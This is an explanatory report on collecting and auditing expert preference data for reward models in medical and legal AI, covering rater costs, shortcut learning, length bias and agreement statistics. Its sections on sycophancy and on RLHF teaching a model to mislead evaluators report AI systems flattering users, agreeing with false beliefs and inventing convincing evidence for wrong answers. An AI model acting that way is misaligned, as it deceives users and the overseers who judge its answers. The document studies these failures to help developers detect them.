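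The 140 questions came from two Reddit forums and were all posted after the training data ended for the model under test, a version of GPT-3. The experts compared GPT-3's answer with a popular human one for 75 questions, and a popular human answer with a less popular one for the other 65. They chose the better answer, explained their choice in a paragraph, and said whether it was difficult. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each judgement and received $3.25 for it, so the 260 judgements cost $845.

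| Field | Experts | Preferred GPT-3 to the human answer | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | – |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 0.65 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The values here range from 0.40 to 0.65, so qualified people often preferred different answers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people weighing qualities such as completeness and clarity differently, not to a failure by the experts.

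They also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) who had rated answers for OpenAI's earlier system WebGPT. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and six of the crowdworkers' explanations. Crowdworkers cared more about conciseness and specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

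This is suggestive, but the two groups judged different questions. The experts' form also asked explicitly about factual errors, and their explanations averaged 174 words compared with 46 for the crowdworkers, so they had more room to mention everything. Each field had only one to three experts, so the results by field reflect the particular people as much as law or economics. The model is also very old, so the preference for its answers over human ones is mainly of historical interest.

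The finding about length has held up better. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68% of the time, compared with 69% for a version of GPT-3 trained on the crowdworkers' comparisons. The experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. Length was also a strong guide to the choices of the surgeons who judged CLR-voyance's answers.

### What a small collection would cost

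Suppose a team wants comparisons for 1,000 questions, with one pair of answers each. One pharmacist judges each of 800 pairs, three judge each of the other 200, and 100 pairs go back a week later to a pharmacist who has already judged them. That makes 800 + 600 + 100 = 1,500 judgements. At the 2023 rate of $3.25 each, they would cost $4,875, a third of which would pay for the second and third opinions and the repeats.

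That rate is well out of date. At 15 to 30 minutes per judgement, it works out at $6.50 to $13 an hour. Lyu and colleagues paid their physicians $24 an hour, and at that rate the same 375 to 750 hours would cost $9,000 to $18,000. At the $400 an hour that some lawyers now earn, the total would be $150,000 to $300,000.

Time per judgement matters just as much and varies widely. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), clinical doctoral students needed about two minutes for a medical question with two responses. At that speed, the whole collection would take 50 hours and cost $1,200 at $24 an hour. Xu's experts had to write a long explanation and give references where they could, which probably accounts for much of the difference. It is worth timing a few dozen pairs before setting a budget and checking whether the faster raters miss errors.

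### Cheaper sources of preference pairs

Because of these costs, many developers look for pairs that need little or no expert time. The main risk is *shortcut learning*, which *DynaCF* (2026) describes as reliance on features that predict the label in the training data but have little to do with the intended task. Common examples of such features are length, formatting and confident wording.

| Source of the pairs | What decides the label | Possible shortcut |
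|---|---|---|
| Expert comparisons | An expert's judgement of both answers | Prefer the longer answer |
| Physicians' answers paired with generated ones | Who wrote the answer | Recognise the physician's style |
| Forum votes | Readers' approval | Prefer whatever is popular on the forum |
| Deliberately altered answers | Which answer was altered | Detect traces of the rewriting |
| AI judges | Another model's verdict | Copy that model's tastes |
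| Clinicians' overrides of software | What the clinician did | Avoid advice that is difficult to follow |

#### Physicians' answers paired with generated ones

Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, built a medical chatbot with formal privacy protection for the patients in its training data. To avoid paying clinicians, Bhujel always labelled the physician's reply in real online consultations as the preferred answer. The rejected answer came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model instructed to reply as a non-expert and avoid a detailed differential diagnosis (a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms). Filters removed very short, repetitive or openly artificial replies, and pairs whose answers were too similar in meaning. The reward model was trained on 27,410 pairs, which would have cost about $89,000 to label at Xu's rate.

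In this dataset, who wrote an answer always determines its label. The reward model can therefore predict the label from greetings, typing habits or the small model's generic tone. The similarity filter may make this easier, because it removes pairs that say nearly the same thing but differ in one important detail. The labels can also be wrong. If a physician had approved ibuprofen for the warfarin patient and Llama had advised asking a pharmacist, the physician's answer would still have been labelled as better. Bhujel does not report having clinicians check the pairs.

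The finished chatbot picks up the physicians' manner. Asked about a father coming out of a coma, it opens with "Thank you for your query" and then says that he is breathing on his own with the help of a machine. It may have learned the greeting earlier in training, when it imitated physicians' replies, so the greeting doesn't prove that the reward model took a shortcut. Three language models that judged the answers scored the chatbot 2.86 overall, compared with 2.48 for a version trained by imitation with the same privacy protection. In a version without privacy protection, automatic checks on 500 prompts found that reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations from 2.2% to 0.8% but increased harmful advice from 0.2% to 1.2%, differences of a few answers each.

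*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests for such a shortcut by checking whether a classifier can tell preferred from rejected answers by style alone, and whether reward models keep their preferences after the answers are reworded. For physician pairs, a developer could have one model rewrite both answers in the same style, then have a clinician confirm that their meaning hasn't changed.

#### Question-answering sites and altered answers

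Question-answering sites offer many answers with votes attached. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, collected 905,000 posts from Stack Exchange, a network of such sites. A model trained on the votes alone gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly, apparently because those answers looked so different from forum posts. Popularity is also a weak guide to medical quality. When Lyu and colleagues had physicians relabel their 7,034 pairs, each physician matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

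Rosset and colleagues therefore constructed further pairs, each meant to teach one quality. For relevance, they paired an answer with a popular answer to a related question. Both were typical forum posts, so their style gave little clue to which was the intended winner. For truthfulness, they had a language model split an answer into separate claims, make the claims false but plausible, and reassemble the answer. They also merged two good answers into a more thorough one, though this risks teaching the reward model to prefer longer answers. Human reviewers checked each kind of pair, and the researchers dropped any kind for which the reviewers preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

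Adding the relevance pairs raised the model's score at ranking Stack Exchange answers from 31.2 to 64.3, though the test itself included answers to related questions. On human comparisons of WebGPT answers, all the constructed pairs together raised accuracy only from 51.1% to 58.1%, and always choosing the longer answer scored 56.7%.

For a specialist system, corrupted answers are probably the most useful of these. A developer can change only "raises" to "lowers" in the sentence about bleeding, so that the two answers differ only in their medical content. Small edits work best, because a full rewrite by a language model introduces other differences.

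#### AI judges

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) put the cost of an AI label at about $0.0011, compared with $0.67 for one from an ordinary human rater. At the AI price, 27,410 labels would cost about $30. As with DeepSeek-V3's labels, the reward model learns the judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4 favors its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models are better judges, though they have biases too.

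More labels don't necessarily improve a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement. Pairs checked by a mix of humans and AI helped much more, and 290,000 of them were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Humans worked on only a couple of percent of the final data, but their work accounted for most of the gains. The material was general and cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. In medicine, it would make sense to have experts do the human share of the work and label a random sample of the pairs the AI judge has already labelled.

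Some shortcuts are too odd to guess in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) searched preference data for surface features that predict which answer wins. Mathematics answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve" had 22.7 times the odds of being preferred. In another subset, answers containing the names of the Harry Potter houses had 3.6 times the odds.

#### Clinicians' overrides of software

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose treating each case where a clinician overrides software as a preference for what the clinician did over what the software recommended. They cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Hospitals already record these overrides, so collecting them takes no extra work, and they come from experts treating real patients.

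Overrides are hard to interpret because clinicians override advice for at least five reasons and don't usually record which one applied. They may know something that isn't in the record, disagree on medical grounds, lack time, have to follow a local protocol, or feel unable to carry out the recommendation. Only medical disagreement bears directly on whether the advice was good. Accepting advice can be just as uninformative if the clinician accepts nearly everything.

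Singh and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure drug that guidelines recommend. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start it because they have never done so, a simple reward model will learn to score the drug poorly and stop recommending it. Patients would lose a treatment that reduces hospital admissions. Singh and colleagues suggest modelling each clinician's competence alongside the reward, but have not yet published a test of the idea. For now, a hospital could add a short menu of reasons to the override button and train only on the overrides marked as medical disagreement.

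## Checking whether preferred answers are correct and safe

Even a careful, sincere expert can prefer an answer for reasons other than correctness or safety, but developers often treat the expert's vote as showing which answer was correct or safe. Suppose two answers both warn the warfarin patient against ibuprofen, but one is easier to read. A pharmacist sensibly picks the clearer one. The label doesn't record why, so the pair mostly trains the reward model to score clear writing higher. If many pairs are like this, the model may learn to score a clear but wrong answer above a correct one that is harder to read.

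A pharmacist can see in seconds that an answer is long and well organised, but may need several minutes to check a dose. After comparing fifty pairs of answers, even a conscientious rater will probably rely on length and organisation some of the time.

Developers can find out how often preferred answers are incorrect or unsafe by asking experts to score both answers on separate criteria, such as accuracy and harmlessness, as well as vote for the one they prefer.

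### The MOOVE study

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, checked whether preferred answers were correct and safe. They used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare language models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with −1 or −2 meaning a clinically meaningful failure.

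For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check the vote against the same clinician's scores for the two answers. The table splits the results into three outcomes:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored worse | Scored the same | Scored better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

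Elhassan and colleagues add the first two outcomes together and report that the chosen answer was no better in 39.0% to 46.0% of votes, depending on the criterion. In 19.8% of votes, it was no better on any criterion.

They also tested which features of the answers predicted the votes, using McFadden's pseudo-R². This measure is 0 when the features predict no better than a coin toss and 1 when they predict every vote with certainty. Differences in accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, while "surface" features (length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness) scored 0.588. The paper concludes that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety.

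### How much of that conclusion survives

Most of the "no better" votes are ties. Two safe answers can easily get the same score on a five-point scale, and the clinician then has to choose on other grounds. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians voted for the answer they had scored as safer about 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). When the accuracy scores differed, they voted for the answer they had scored as more accurate about 97% of the time. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because a clinician who has picked a winner may also score it generously, and clinicians can't mark down errors they have missed.

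The pseudo-R² figures don't show that presentation matters more than safety either. The pseudo-R² for all the features together is 0.731, far less than the sum of the two groups' separate figures, so the groups overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises it by 0.18, and doing the reverse raises it by 0.14. It is also odd to count completeness as a surface feature, since omitting the bleeding risk from an answer about warfarin makes it both incomplete and unsafe.

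The comparison between whole models is weaker still. A figure in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but it is unclear whether the calculation used preference scores or rank numbers. With scores, the result would mean that preferred models failed less often, which would count against the paper's argument, while with rank numbers it would mean they failed more often. Recalculating with preference scores from the 12 models in the main table gives about −0.06, practically no relationship. With so few models, the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and +0.5. The models also faced different cases, and only those that can read images had to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces used to diagnose heart problems.

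The paper's analysis by answer length has a similar problem. It gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% to 50%, although no model in the main table exceeds 18%. Until someone explains the difference, the finding that longer answers fail more often is not reliable.

About four in ten votes carry no information about which answer is less harmful, so a reward model trained on those votes will learn mostly from other differences between the answers. Labels rarely favour the more harmful answer, but at a rate of 4%, a dataset of 27,000 pairs would contain more than 1,000 such labels.

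A vote also only compares answers, so the preferred answer can still be dangerous. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a close second in preference. Differences in the cases may explain part of that gap, but neither failure rate can be inferred from the preference scores.

Failures were also concentrated in certain fields. Clinicians scored 89.9% of answers about ECGs as failing on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 38.2% in pathology and 3.6% in reproductive health. Clinicians comparing two ECG readings must often have been choosing between two failing answers. General surgery had no failures in 41 answers, but with so few answers the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

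### Length

In the studies described earlier, experts usually chose the longer answer. Length is easy to measure, but this preference is hard to interpret because longer answers are sometimes better. A systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that AI answers tended to be longer than physicians' and that people often judged them more complete and informative. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore allows a reward model to take length into account, as long as length alone doesn't make it prefer an incorrect answer.

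Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried to separate length from quality in legal work. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Fifty-one practising lawyers then judged the answers, comparing them in pairs for some tasks and scoring them with expert-written rubrics for others. The lawyers favoured the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when comparing and 54.2% of the time when scoring. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement instead of 4.7. This is evidence for spending lawyers' time on comparisons, but in 99.3% of the pairs the answer of higher intended quality was also the longer one.

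For a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The researchers kept each excellent answer and regenerated the weaker one to a new target length:

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent answer and $w_B$ the number in the original weaker one. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker answer would have about 3,000. The gap stays the same size but now favours the weaker answer.

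The excellent answers had won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change, and won only 43.7% after it. Yang and colleagues interpret this with a simple model, in which $Q$ is the advantage that comes from quality and $L$ the advantage that comes from being longer:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the excellent answers was associated with length. This estimate is rough, since the share left for quality could be anywhere from 6% to 57%, and a weaker answer with three times as many words may contain more useful analysis. The follow-up also covered only comparisons, so it doesn't show whether rubric scores would have been more reliable.

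Corrections for length can be too strong. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* finds that some recent reward models now penalise length.

### Confidence

There is less evidence about confident wording. Elhassan and colleagues found that refusals and advice to seek further care barely predicted votes (a pseudo-R² of 0.0002), but such answers were rare, and the analysis did not include how confident the answers sounded. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to a chatbot's medical advice, confident or tentative phrasing made little difference, because participants generally rated the chatbot as confident either way. They often, but not always, recognised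 inaccurate advice. The participants were not specialists, so the effect of confident wording on expert raters is still unknown.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Suppose the patient writes, "I've read that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin as long as I eat first." Some answers will agree and others will correct the claim. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when raters' votes will push a model towards agreeing.

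Their analysis looks at pairs with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. For each pair, let $p$ be the share of raters who would choose the agreeing answer. The bias is

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

over all such pairs. If $B$ is positive and the reward model fits the raters' choices well, agreeing answers will get higher scores on average. Even light training against that reward model will then make the answering model agree with false beliefs more often.

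Strong preferences count for much more than weak ones in this average. If raters favour the agreeing answer by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99% to 1% in the tenth, $B$ is about −0.28, so the reward model still favours correction on average. A few pairs in which pharmacists almost unanimously reject dangerous agreement can therefore outweigh many in which raters slightly prefer a sympathetic answer.

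Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions, adding to each a user's false belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers got the higher average score. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, sampling more increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The questions covered general knowledge, and the researchers had instructed a model to write the agreeing answers, so the rate for a medical system could be quite different.

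They also suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when people judge answers to their own questions, because those people hold the misconception in the question. If so, a pharmacist's ranking should be safer than the patient's rating, unless the pharmacist shares the misconception.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it after three days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal.

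### Whether training on approval makes errors more convincing

If raters approve of wrong answers that sound right, training could teach a model to write more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long stories and articles by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, then had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right.

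With a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points but hardly improved the answers' accuracy. Evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the training and 70.2% after it. The trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers.

In a later re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question the cause. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the original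 experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that many companies also cut long texts short, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some real projects, but it makes the result a warning about training with missing evidence much more than about RLHF in general. In a specialist system that uses retrieval, the raters and the reward model both need the passages that the answering model received.

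More recently, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the factors that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The study measured changes in people's political views, so it is only indirect evidence about how experts rank medical or legal answers.

### An audit for preference data

High agreement between raters does not show that their votes track correctness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which agreement checks will then miss. If every pharmacist ranks answers at the end of a long shift, for example, they may all favour the one that is easiest to read. A developer can check the votes more directly:

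1. **Collect scores beside the votes.** For a random sample of about 300 pairs, ask the rater to score both answers for accuracy, harmlessness, completeness and clarity after voting. Have a second expert score some of the answers one at a time, without seeing the vote.
2. **Calculate the contradiction rate.** For each criterion, count how often the chosen answer scored worse, the same or better, and keep ties separate. Twelve contradictions in 300 pairs is 4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 7%. Elhassan and colleagues reversed the vote whenever the rejected answer had scored higher on accuracy or harmlessness. For training data, it is safer to have an expert look at the pair again, because the mistake may be in the score.
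3. **Compare pairs of similar length.** Work out how often the more accurate answer wins when it is longer, when the two lengths are within about 10% of each other, and when it is shorter. A steep fall across these groups suggests that length is deciding votes. If the more accurate answer is almost never shorter, lengthen some of the weaker answers, as Yang and colleagues did.
4. **Vary what the user believes.** Ask the same question neutrally, with a correct belief and with a false one, and have experts compare agreeing and correcting answers to each version. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately, because an answer can be polite without accepting a false premise.
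5. **Report failure rates by specialty.** Count the answers that fail outright, including those that won their comparison, and give the number of answers checked. Keep questions with images separate from text-only ones. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers in that specialty without a single failure.

If both answers in a pair are unsafe, the developer should leave the pair out of the training data or add a safe answer for the expert to rank above them.

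## Measuring how far experts disagree, and why

Before training a reward model on experts' rankings, a developer needs to know how often the experts disagree and why. Disagreements caused by mistakes, vague instructions and real differences of opinion each need a different remedy.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It makes raters look better than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two pharmacists each sort 100 answers into safe and unsafe. They both call 91 answers safe and one unsafe, and they split on the other eight, with each pharmacist calling four of those unsafe. Their raw agreement is 92%. But each of them calls 95% of answers safe, so they would usually agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. The agreement expected by chance is

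$$p_e = 0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

The result is on the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa given for Xu's experts, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, also describe a measure of agreement on the rarer verdict alone. The two pharmacists gave ten "unsafe" verdicts between them, and only two of those were for the same answer, so this measure is 20%, meaning that when one pharmacist called an answer unsafe, the other agreed one time in five.

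In Vanbelle and colleagues' example, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on only 85% of them, yet their kappa is 0.69 because both verdicts are common. In practice, agreement can also be high while kappa is low. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records and agreed 97% of the time on one item, with a kappa of 0.027.

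Kappa is simpler to calculate for preference pairs. If raters must choose one of two answers and the order is random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors therefore gives a kappa of about 0.46, and the 80% among Xu's experts gives about 0.6. Estimates from small samples are imprecise, so with 80% agreement on 100 pairs, the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.73. For whole rankings, Kendall's W measures agreement on a scale from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

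When raters give scores instead of verdicts, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as a ratio:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between answers}}{\text{variance between answers} + \text{unwanted variance}}$$

The unwanted variance comes from the raters. An ICC can be low because raters disagree a lot or because the answers are all about equally good. If the unwanted variance is 0.3, the ICC is 0.75 when the variance between answers is 0.9, but only 0.25 when it is 0.1.

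The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has two main versions. *Absolute agreement* counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, and *consistency* ignores it. If one rater scores four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is about 0.77. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when raters differ in strictness. The distinction is important for preference data because these two raters would rank the answers identically.

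### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most detailed study of expert disagreement over chatbot answers is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which looks at mental health. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions and encouraging drug use. The messages varied in the severity of the problem and how directly the user described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, giving 360 answers.

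Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising. Each then independently scored every answer on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that suits ordered scores) and each psychiatrist's average score.

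| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
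| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

An ICC below 0.40 is poor by a common rule of thumb, and every factor's ICC is below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is still fair at best.

Much of the disagreement was in the same direction, with Rater A scoring higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The largest gap was on boundaries, which covers how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Rater A averaged 1.69 points higher there. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

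Jafari and colleagues report that raters disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. They measured disagreement as the average distance of scores from the three raters' mean. It was 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). However, the paper's table shows a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for answers about hallucinations. The individual answers are better evidence for the claim, since seven of the ten most disputed were about suicide or self-harm.

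The psychiatrists probably didn't make a separate judgement for each of the eight factors. Their scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so they seem to have based both on one general impression of risk.

### Three clinical outlooks

Each psychiatrist then gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes, and Jafari and colleagues found a different outlook in each:

- **Rater A put safety first.** This psychiatrist began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone. Answers that avoided active harm generally passed, even if they did little to help.
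- **Rater B cared most about engagement.** A safe answer could still fail if it was so cold or generic that the person closed the chat and didn't try again.
- **Rater C emphasised cultural context.** Advice that suits one community may be wrong for another, and a chatbot can't tell who is reading.

These outlooks help explain the scores for boundaries. Rater C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that averaging the scores gives a number that matches no expert's clinical judgement. They doubt further discussion would help, since it might only pressure the experts to conform.

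### How much of the disagreement is principled

The study shows that three qualified people can differ consistently after shared training. It is much weaker evidence about the cause.

The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so it can't separate the effect of the outlook from the effect of the person. The three psychiatrists also differed in specialty and had between 4 and 13 years of experience. Each scored each answer only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently.

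The boundaries scale was also ambiguous. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. An answer that recommends a doctor, avoids diagnosis and never mentions being an AI partly fits both descriptions. Rater C seems to have scored by the disclaimer and Rater A by the recommendation. Their values may well have determined how each read the scale, but separate questions about the disclaimer and the recommendation might have removed much of the gap between their scores.

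Alpha can fall below zero simply because raters differ in strictness. If three raters gave every answer a 4, a 3 and a 2 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5, although they never put any two answers in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. However, the ICC for boundaries is small but positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended slightly to rise and fall together.

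Jafari and colleagues describe Rater C as finding the answers both more harmful and less helpful than the other raters did. They take high harm scores to mean more harm, but in the printed rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, Rater C considered the answers less harmful than the other two raters did.

It is also hard to predict from these scores how the psychiatrists would have ranked the answers. Agreement might have been better, because rankings remove differences in strictness. But on boundaries, Rater C gave both answers a 2 in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs, so most of this rater's comparisons would have been ties.

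Finally, the psychiatrists saw only one message and one answer, without a patient history or a patient in front of them. Rater B described having to picture the person receiving the answer, and added that another rater might picture someone else. Two psychiatrists with the same values could therefore disagree just because they pictured different people.

A much larger study suggests that missing information contributes to disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. At least one physician dissented in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict physicians were overall accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

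Other physicians had already labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Kind of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the question left out information, but no more often when medicine had no settled answer. This suggests that a developer can reduce some disagreement by giving raters more information. The effect is modest, since these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

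The physicians may still have differed in their values, because the 2.4% measures only whether some physicians are stricter across the board. A physician who is strict about emergencies but relaxed about disclaimers could appear average overall. That pattern would be part of the 81.8%, along with inconsistency, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice. The task was also narrower than the psychiatrists', with yes-or-no criteria instead of broad qualities such as empathy. The relative importance of these causes seems to vary between tasks. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, annotators' stable tendencies mattered more than the ambiguity of the items.

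### Finding the cause

A developer can test for each cause on a sample of disputed pairs.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Repeat the pair unchanged after several days | Raters reverse their own choices |
| Unclear instructions | Re-brief the raters, or split a vague criterion into separate questions | Raters come to agree |
| Missing information | Add details about the patient, or the source passages | Raters come to agree |
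| Differing competence | Test raters on pairs that a reference work can settle | One rater makes clearly more mistakes |
| Differing values | Compare choices within and between raters, then interview them | Raters know the facts, stand by their choices and still disagree |

Experts will disagree a little less when they rate disputed pairs a second time, even if nothing has changed, because some of the original disagreement came from slips. Some pairs therefore need to be repeated unchanged as a baseline. Suppose pharmacists disagree on 120 pairs, and the developer repeats 40 unchanged, 40 with the patient's other medicines and test results added, and 40 after a new briefing. If the pharmacists still disagree on 70% of the unchanged pairs but only 40% of those with added information, the information probably accounts for the 30-point difference. With groups this small, the margin of error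 on that difference is about 20 points either way, so the test will only detect large effects. The new briefing has to come last because raters can't forget it when they rate the other pairs.

Even specialists can disagree with their own earlier judgments when they assess the same item again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies showing atypia, a borderline finding, and reached the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), experts rescored business proposals after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point. The sample may have been as small as eight scores, since all the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5.

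A rater can be consistent and still wrong, so it also helps to have raters review the reasons given for each ranking. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. They then judged whether their own and their colleagues' explanations made sense. Their apparent differences of opinion often involved errors. Similarly, a pharmacist who justified a ranking by writing "paracetamol is an anti-inflammatory" might notice the mistake on rereading and withdraw the ranking, or a colleague might catch it.

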